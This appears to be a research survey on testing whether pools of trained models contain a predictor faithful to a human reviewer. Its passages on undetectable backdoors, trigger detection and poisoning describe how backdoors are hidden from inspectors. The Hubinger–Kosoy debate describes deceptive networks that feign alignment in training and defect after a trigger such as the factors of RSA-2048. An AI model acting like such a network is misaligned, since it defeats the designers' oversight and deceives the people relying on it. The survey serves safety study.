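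The saving depends on knowing how the inputs vary together. If this is unknown, the estimate takes more examples. Kong and Valiant prove that with no restriction on the data, telling a perfect linear rule from pure noise takes a number of examples at least proportional to d. For yes-or-no answers, their method also requires normally distributed inputs and labels that follow a particular statistical model, and their results do not cover cases where one answer is more common than the other, such as a reviewer who refuses one request in 1,000. The method extends to weighted sums of fixed features computed from the inputs, so it could assess a new final layer on top of a frozen neural network, but not a network that learns its own features.

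*Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) makes weaker assumptions about the data but treats a simpler pool. Each candidate answers "yes" when a number falls within any of up to d intervals, like a rule that flags transactions between certain amounts. The system has a large supply of unlabeled examples and chooses which ones to have labeled. It can estimate the best candidate's error to within ε using about (1/ε⁶) × log(1/ε) labels, regardless of d.

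Earlier work by Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues came closer to testing realizability. With about 1/ε⁴ labels, their method distinguishes the case where the same pool contains a perfect candidate from the case where its best error is above ε, but it may reject a pool whose best candidate is slightly off. Blum and Hu want a more lenient test. If a target takes 10,000 intervals to describe exactly but 100 intervals describe it almost perfectly, for example, they want the test to accept the pool with 100 intervals. The older method's strictness is an advantage for a scheme that needs a faithful predictor, but the method guarantees no particular answer when the best error is between zero and ε.

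Blum and Hu also estimate how well a learning algorithm would do if someone labeled all its data. Their simplest example is the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new question the label of the most similar training example. The system draws a random question, finds its nearest neighbor among the unlabeled examples, asks for both labels and checks whether they agree. Estimating the error rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² repetitions, or 10,000 for one percentage point. This needs few labels because each prediction depends on only one. A neural network's prediction may depend on all the training data, so labels can't be saved this way. *Active Local Learning* (2020) extends error estimation to functions whose output can change only at a limited rate, and the number of labels needed does not depend on that rate.

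### Proofs that a model is close to the best in its class

A powerful but untrusted party may already have searched the pool. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a company that offers a model for a million dollars. The buyer finds that it is 80 per cent accurate, but whether that is good depends on how accurate the best model of the same class could be. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies how the seller could prove that the model is within ε of the best to a buyer who has much less data and does not trust the seller.

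Such a proof could also show that the class contains no faithful predictor. If the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the proof places it within one percentage point of the best in its class, then every model in the class is wrong at least 19 per cent of the time. The buyer would learn this without testing the other models.

Checking the seller's model is easy if the buyer already knows that some model in the class has an error of at most ε/2. The buyer then tests the seller's model on about 1/ε² random examples, however large the class is. Without that knowledge, the buyer also has to estimate the best possible error in the class, which Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues show can be much harder. The easy test therefore can't check realizability, because it assumes nearly the same thing.

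The cost depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of questions on which its members can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For one class of dimension d, a proof takes about √d/ε^2.5 examples. Shafer summarizes how it works:

1. The seller sends a simplified description of how questions and answers are distributed, divided into about d/ε cells.
2. The buyer draws random examples and tests whether the description is accurate.

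An accurate description of a distribution is enough to calculate the lowest possible error without more data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds, more generally, that verifying a learner and testing a description of a distribution are closely related problems.

The saving in examples is limited. According to Shafer, checking takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples for every class of dimension d. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. The table below gives approximate numbers of labeled examples for d = 1 million, ignoring constant factors. For linear functions, the precision refers to the share of the variation explained.

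| Task | Within 10% | Within 1% | Within one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the best linear function's error (Kong and Valiant) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| Estimate the best union of intervals' error (Blum and Hu) | 2.3 million | 4.6 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10³⁷ |
| Check an interactive proof, for the class in Shafer's example | 320,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| Learn a nearly best candidate without help | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

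These methods can show with relatively few answers that a pool is bad, but they need extremely many to measure error as precisely as a nearly faithful predictor requires. The direct test of 1,000 candidates needed only 9.9 million answers because one error is enough to fail a candidate. Estimating an unknown error rate to within ε generally takes at least 1/ε² answers.

Later protocols cover richer classes of functions. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives two. One is for functions that depend on only k of their inputs, and the buyer needs about 2^k examples. The other is for a class of logical circuits with a fixed number of layers, which is closer to neural networks, but it guarantees only an error within some factor of the best, and that factor grows with input length. Both protocols assume that all inputs are equally likely, which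 is not true of the requests a reviewer sees.

Gur and colleagues have a protocol for any class of yes-or-no functions, including neural networks with yes-or-no outputs, in which the buyer needs only a constant number of labeled examples. But the seller must have unlimited computing power and be able to ask for the right answer to any question. When the right answers come from a busy human, the seller's queries would take up the time the system was supposed to save.

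### What the weights can reveal

A test samples a candidate's behavior, whereas the weights determine all of it. But even someone who understood the weights completely would know only how the candidate would answer, and whether it is faithful also depends on how the person would answer. Inspection is useful mainly for finding questions on which a candidate behaves unusually, so that the system can ask the person those questions.

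This search can fail if someone hid the unusual behavior on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company gives the model a backdoor, a secret mechanism that changes its output in response to a hidden signal. The company can then get any loan approved by slightly altering the application, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount. Random spot checks miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the signal.

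Their most general result covers every model but assumes that the inspector cannot read the weights. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any model so that nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the original and altered versions differ, even by running both as often as time allows.

The other results allow the inspector to read the weights and the training data, but they apply only to two simple kinds of model. One, called random Fourier features, computes a weighted sum of randomly chosen wave-like functions. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units. In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the altered model from an honest one. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that a problem called continuous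 learning with errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof for the network assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

So if these assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can work for every model. The proofs do not cover the deep networks in use today, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the attack extends to other popular training methods. They also describe a way to block the attack: the client supplies the random numbers, and the company proves that it did the training correctly. This is much more work for the company, and it helps only if the client knows exactly which training procedure to ask for.

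### Catching a bad input when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues set the inspector an easier task. The inspector does not have to say whether a model has a backdoor, only whether a particular input triggers one. For a system that can abstain, this would often be enough, since it could query the person whenever an input looked suspicious. They formulate the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
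2. Chance selects the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class, which must differ from the original on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, either one could serve as the original and the other as the altered version, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. The two formulas that differ on a single string have the same symmetry, so only the source can show which of them is faithful.

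With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of answers the attacker alters, is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender trains new functions on small random samples of the suspect function's answers, then checks whether most of them agree with the suspect function on the input in question. The samples are small enough that most contain no altered answers, so the new functions tend to give the original answer. If d is a million and the attacker alters one answer in ten billion, the chance of failure is on the order of one in 10,000.

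When computing time is limited, the defense still works for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. It fails for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. An attacker can then hide a changed answer so well that the defender does hardly better than guessing.

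For some classes of functions, the defender can also use a function's structure. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the tree is small and all inputs are equally likely, an input that leads to an unusually long series is suspicious. The defender can check the length by running the tree once. But looking for unusual activity does not always work. The longer formula in the earlier example has an equivalent version in which every logical gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so nothing rare happens at any single gate when the exceptional input arrives. Rewriting the formula would expose the exception, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defense might have to simplify a function before inspecting it.

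### Attackers and ordinary training

These impossibility results concern deliberate concealment. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a model that, without anyone planning it, behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits used in their proof, although a trained network could still be too tangled for people to understand. Unlike the defender in the game, the designers also have the training data and can follow the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger.

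But the favorable results do not carry over to ordinary training either. When a fault arises by itself, no rule ensures that its trigger is chosen at random. The defense that trains new functions and takes a vote is also less convincing, because a similar learning process produced the fault. The new functions may share the fault and so agree on the wrong answer, as the survivors did in the earlier example.

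*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) rules out one form of concealment in trained models. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attacker can install a backdoor only if training learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training procedure and recover the rule about equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, training cannot install the backdoor.

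Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the key was random and recovering it meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The theorem does not cover attackers who alter the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or optimize the training inputs against a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs labeled as triggering the backdoor. Kaneko points out that access to the weights does not by itself provide these examples, and that an attacker can make triggers rare or hard to recognize. Designers checking a pool for a faithful predictor usually have no such examples, because they do not yet know which questions,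 if any, the candidates get wrong.

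## Whether pools of trained neural networks contain a faithful predictor

Tests and inspection cannot confirm that a pool has a faithful member, but designers might have other grounds for expecting one. The usual ground is that a large neural network can compute almost any function, presumably including the one that takes a person's questions to that person's answers. This argument runs together three claims:

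- Existence: some setting of the network's weights is faithful.
- Reachability: the training procedure can find such a setting.
- Inclusion: the trained networks that the designers actually keep include one.

An elimination scheme needs inclusion. The flexibility of neural networks supports only existence.

### What a large network can represent

The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in the late 1980s, guarantees that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive tolerance, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region. But the theorem does not limit the network's size, so it does not establish that a given network is large enough.

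A network with P weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16P) settings, while there are 2^(2^n) ways to answer all yes-or-no questions that are n bits long. A network needs at least 69 billion weights to be able to represent all of these ways for 40-bit questions, and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 100-bit questions. A much smaller network may be enough to match a person's answers, because they are far more regular than an arbitrary function, but the theorem does not establish that regularity.

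Flexibility also lets unfaithful settings fit the training data. Suppose a network can fit all its training data along with any pattern of answers to 20 further yes-or-no questions. Then at least 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, fit the training data equally well but answer those 20 questions differently, and only one of the 2²⁰ patterns of answers is right.

Vanessa Kosoy touches on reachability in the comments on Cohen's post about imitation learning. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can express any program, but results in computational complexity rule out that training can find any program. In Kaneko's experiment with secret keys, for example, the language models stayed at chance on a rule that anyone with the key could compute.

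Even if training can produce a faithful network, a pool of practical size may not contain one. If one training run in 100 produced a faithful network and the runs were independent, a pool would need 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. At one run in a million, it would need about 3 million. If the training procedure never produces a faithful network, no number of runs is enough.

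### What gradient descent leaves out

Cohen's imitator assigns a weight to every policy in its pool. Gradient descent produces a single network, with no list of alternatives. It starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data.

Evan Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process that selects a model, not the model it selects. Hubinger then said he was much more excited about the work, but he kept a narrower objection, that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. He thought more computing power would not remove this difference, because however much designers had,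 they would rather run a more efficient local search than compare every hypothesis.

Christiano objects that searching for a neural network resembles searching for the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Hubinger makes the same comparison in his exchange with Kosoy. If gradient descent finds roughly the heaviest hypothesis, he sees no easy way to make it return the N heaviest, which Cohen's top set requires. He adds that the presence of a correct model somewhere in the space of models is "cold comfort" if a deceptive one is easier to find.

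Kosoy doesn't accept that there is a sharp divide. Any effective learning algorithm should approximate Bayesian updating at least in the sense that it learns from a reasonable number of examples, relative to some rich prior. Kosoy suggests several ways to get a range of hypotheses out of deep learning:

- Train a population of networks from different random starting points, perhaps with noise added to the training, and check how well they agree.
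- For each prediction, train another network to make the opposite prediction, then compare how long the two took to train or how large their weights are.
- Estimate confidence from a mathematical approximation that treats very wide networks as a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

The comparison with an opposite network is attractive because it looks for a rival on the question at hand. If a network that answers "no" fits the past data about as easily as one that answers "yes", the data don't determine the answer and the system should query. The comparison would take a lot of compute, since every prediction could require a training run, and Kosoy describes the whole list as "nowhere near the solution".

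In reply to the idea of a population of networks, Hubinger argued that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. He cited evidence that large networks vary little from run to run, and he expected them to vary even less as they grew. This empirical claim bears directly on whether a pool contains a faithful predictor.

### Cohen's reply to Demski

Three months later, in the comments on his own post, Demski wrote that the most important shortcut in deep learning is that it represents one hypothesis at a time. The obvious substitute for Cohen's top set is N separate training runs, which take N times as much compute to train and to use. He expects N to be very large. At least one of the networks has to be benign and as capable as any malign one, because otherwise it could fall behind and drop out of the set. For imitation, he takes this to mean that one network has to learn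 to imitate the human exactly.

Saving snapshots from a single training run would take less compute, but Demski thinks it is a bad idea. The snapshots would be similar, so their agreement would mean little. The early ones would be worse, so many of the disagreements would be useless. He also cites research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that are present at the start and account for much of what it later learns. If a malign structure is there at the end of training, its precursors were probably there all along. Separate random starts avoid this problem only if some of them lack such precursors, and he expects nearly all of them to have them if the network is large enough.

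Cohen answered that if local search is good enough to produce general intelligence, it must be searching in regions where diverse hypotheses lie close together. He did not propose training a language model from 10¹⁰⁰ starting points, and did not think it would help much. Demski then asked how one would check for consensus if a single network already contained a large ensemble. Cohen replied that someone who accepted his theory and expected advanced AI to consist of neural networks could credit him with reducing the problem to "diverse-model-extraction from a neural network". If anyone could do this extraction, it would also answer Hubinger and Christiano.

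He did not claim to know how to do the extraction, which he described as a potentially hard problem that might be tractable. He argued that ten hours of failed attempts were no reason to abandon the only theoretical solution available. Demski said people he knew had spent far longer on the consensus approach before judging it fruitless.

Reducing one problem to another helps only if the second is easier, and here the second contains much of the first. Someone who extracts 100 diverse predictors from a network still needs one of them to be faithful, and none will be if training never produced a faithful predictor inside the network.

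### Training one network to abstain

Kosoy also proposed a way to do without a pool of networks. The designers would generate a huge number of artificial worlds at random, favoring those that a short program can describe, and train one network to make predictions in all of them. The network could also decline to predict, for a reward of zero. If it assigns an answer the probability *p* and the true probability is *q*, the reward for predicting is

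1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (*p* + ε)/(*q* + ε) over all the answers,

where δ and ε are small numbers that the designers choose.

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a perfect prediction scores 0.1, while giving a probability of 0.5 to an answer whose true probability is 0.001 scores about −41. A prediction gets a positive reward only when the largest ratio of predicted to true probability is below about 1.11, so a network that does well has learned to abstain unless it can avoid serious overestimates. Like Cohen's rule of taking the lowest plausible probability, the reward penalizes overestimates and leaves the doubtful cases to the person. Kosoy thought this particular formula was probably not quite right.

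Hubinger objected that a reward does not determine what a network learns. In Cohen's scheme the true model has to approve every action, but here there is only one model and nothing to check it against. Kosoy answered that the training record would be evidence. If the network would be in use for a time *t*, running it for that long in each of *n* artificial worlds would reduce the chance of failure to the order of 1/*n*. Hubinger replied that a deceptive network could wait for a sign that training was over. For example, a network that misbehaves only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor yet, would pass any test its designers could construct.

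Kosoy countered that such a sign would not exist if the real world came from the same distribution as the artificial ones, because the network could not tell training from use. Hubinger considered this impossible for any competitive system, since text from the internet alone reveals the date and much else. Kosoy concluded that they disagreed about realizability rather than deep learning. That seems right for Kosoy's proposal, whose guarantee replaces the assumption about a pool of networks with an assumption that the real world is typical of a distribution of worlds.

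They also disagreed about which kind of network is easier to find. Hubinger argued that a network with any of many simple goals can perform well in training by pretending, whereas a network that has the intended goal must encode that more complicated goal. Kosoy answered that a network that errs on purpose must already contain the information that the data allow more than one answer, so a search strong enough to find it should also be able to find one that uses this information to abstain. Hubinger thought this second network would be harder for a local search to reach. Neither had a theorem about gradient descent, and Kosoy asked for a simple mathematical model of the claim. The model Hubinger gave compares the lengths of the two networks' goals but does not model the search.

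### The same wrong answers from different models

Hubinger's 2021 prediction was about networks from one training process, so it might not apply to models collected from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether such models make different mistakes. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards: 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

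| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random among wrong options | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, average over all pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

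Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by random guessing. The last three rows come from a statistical model that separates the effects. On HELM, accuracy matters far more to agreement than a shared developer does, so buying the best models from different companies is a poor way to get diversity. Models from different developers can also make almost the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

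Under the unanimity rule, two models that are both wrong trigger a query if they give different answers. By these figures, that happens in 40 per cent of such cases on HELM, against 67 per cent with random guessing.

The average agreement between pairs of models does not determine how often a larger pool agrees. Suppose that on every HELM question, one tempting wrong option attracts about 75.5 per cent of the models that err, independently of one another, and the other two wrong options share the rest equally. Two erring models then agree 60 per cent of the time, but ten agree only 6 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that all erring models choose the same option on 40 per cent of the questions and choose among the wrong options at random on the rest. Two models still agree 60 per cent of the time, but ten now agree 40 per cent of the time. A designer deciding whether to add a tenth model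 needs to know how often the whole pool agrees on a wrong answer.

Some of the agreement may also come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the true answer, they are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose this happens on 2 per cent of the questions, and that when two models really do both err, each picks one of three wrong options independently at random. Two weak models that both err on another 40 per cent of the questions would then seem to make the same mistake in about 37 per cent of their joint errors. For strong models that both err on only another 4 per cent, the figure would be 56 per cent. Faulty keys could therefore explain some of the increase in agreement with accuracy, but not why models from the same company are more alike.

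*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities the models give to each option. The correction for accuracy matters because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 80 per cent of questions even if they share no errors. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves.

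Kim and colleagues confirmed a related effect when they used a model's answers in place of the answer key. The model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their errors as correct wherever it had made the same ones. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. An elimination scheme that used a strong model in place of the busy human would likewise favor candidates that shared the strong model's mistakes.

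In their hiring simulation, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings were independent and random. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate, but it shows that 20 models can provide far fewer than 20 independent rankings.

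The most direct evidence on whether a pool contains a faithful predictor comes from questions that every member gets wrong. If the answer key is right, such a question rules out an exactly faithful member. In *LLMs as a Jury*, nearly a quarter of the panels' unanimous answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues compared the errors of every pair of models on the leaderboards, which required every model to have made some errors. This also suggests that none of those models was exactly faithful.

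These studies use questions with known answers, so the source is an answer key rather than a particular person, who may be harder to imitate. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. A pool of models clustered around a common answer might include none that answers like an unusual reviewer. The models in the answer-key studies were also mostly ordinary products that nobody had designed to deceive, so the figures don't measure how often an adversarial candidate would match the others on a test and depart from them later.

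### Models that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Training can produce different kinds of model even when their errors on a leaderboard are similar. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A task is underspecified if many different predictors do equally well on the available data. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied many times more on some kinds of distorted image, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found the same pattern in medical imaging and language tasks.

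Rerunning the training does produce some variety, contrary to the strongest reading of Hubinger's claim. But all 50 copies of ResNet-50 in the pool misclassified most of the heavily pixelated images, so some candidates were better than others, but none was good.

Two methods from 2022 try to produce more useful variety. Both train models to fit labeled training data while differing on unlabeled examples from the new situation.

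- DivDis, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, trains one network with several output layers, or heads. It penalizes mutual information between the heads on the unlabeled data, meaning the extent to which one head's answer helps to predict another's. A few new labels then show which head to use.
- D-BAT, by Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues, trains one model after another. For yes-or-no questions, each new model pays a penalty of −log(*d*) on an unlabeled example, where *d* is the probability that its answer differs from the earlier model's.

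In the parable of the tanks, both methods aim to produce one model that classifies photographs by the tank and one that classifies them by the weather. Whether they succeed depends on the unlabeled photographs. If sunny and cloudy photographs of each army's tanks are equally common, the two models are statistically independent, so DivDis does not penalize the pair. D-BAT does, because it penalizes every agreement and the models agree on half of the photographs. If the unlabeled photographs show only American tanks in sunshine and Soviet tanks under cloud, the two models always disagree. That is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis gives the pair its maximum penalty because either model's output determines the other's.

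Harold Benoit and colleagues tested this dependence in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2024). They found that each method works well only near its own favorable mix of unlabeled data. Performance also depends heavily on the architecture and pretraining, and on standard image tasks, using the second-best choice lowered accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. Enlarging the pool by producing more hypotheses did not, in practice, make up for these problems.

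Suppose that *c* yes-or-no cues, such as tank type, brightness and camera angle, always agree in the training data. Only two of the 2^*c* combinations of cues then appear there, and a rule may treat the others in any way, so 2^(2^*c* − 2) rules fit the training data perfectly. That is four rules for two cues, 64 for three and about a billion for five. Preferring rules that disagree does not favor the right one. The method relies on gradient descent to settle on simple rules that each follow a single cue, and on the right rule being one of them.

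Results for such methods usually give the accuracy of one selected model or of a vote, and either can be high whether or not the pool contains a faithful predictor. A user of an elimination scheme has more use for the accuracy of the best member, which measures how close the pool comes to containing one. Coverage, the share of questions on which at least one member is right, can be much higher than that accuracy because different members may be right on different questions. If two heads are right on 85 and 60 per cent of the shifted questions, coverage is at least 85 per cent and could be as high as 100 per cent. Full coverage is necessary for an exactly faithful member but not sufficient, as the earlier example of three candidates whose errors never coincide shows.

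### An experiment that would measure inclusion

A researcher could measure inclusion directly by training many more networks than any practical scheme would use and drawing smaller pools from them.

1. Choose a trusted source, for instance one experienced reviewer, and a set of questions that differs from the training data in a realistic way. Ask some questions twice to find out how often the reviewer's own answers change.
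2. Train 256 networks in each of several ways: with different seeds only, with different data and architectures, and with a method such as DivDis or D-BAT.
3. Count how many of the 256 answer the shifted questions with an error rate below a tolerance τ.
4. For pools of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 networks, work out how often a random pool contains at least one of these.

The last step requires no further training. If *K* of the 256 networks meet the tolerance, the chance that a random pool of size *N* includes at least one of them is 1 minus the share of size-*N* pools that contain none. With *K* = 4, the results are as follows.

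| Size of pool | Chance of a member within the tolerance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 16 | 23% |
| 64 | 69% |
| 128 | 94% |

If none of the 256 met the tolerance, the researcher could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.2 per cent of runs of that kind would meet it. A rate of one in 1,000 would still be possible, but anyone relying on such a rate would need thousands of networks, with the burden that Demski described.

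The test needs many questions because some networks will pass by luck. Suppose τ is 1 per cent and all 256 networks have a true error rate of 1.2 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, each has about a 35 per cent chance of making ten errors or fewer, so about 90 unfaithful networks would appear to qualify. With 20,000 questions, only about one would. A much stricter tolerance would require the large samples that make faithfulness so hard to confirm by testing.

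The researcher should also plot the share of questions that no network gets right against the size of the pool. Suppose that every network fails on the same 3 per cent of questions and errs independently on 7.2 per cent of the others, so that each has an error rate of about 10 per cent. The share that no network gets right is then 3.5 per cent for two networks and 3.0 per cent for four, and it stays there as more are added. If all errors were independent, it would be 0.01 per cent for four networks. A curve that levels off above zero shows that networks trained this way all fail on some of the same questions, and that adding more of them will not produce a faithful member.

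To test the effect of adversarial candidates, a second team could train a few networks to imitate the reviewer except on a secret type of question, and add them to the pools. These networks would raise the measured rate of inclusion unless the test happened to contain such questions. The experiment would therefore have to report results with and without the secret questions. The difference would show how far a favorable curve can be trusted when some candidates are trained to err only on certain questions.
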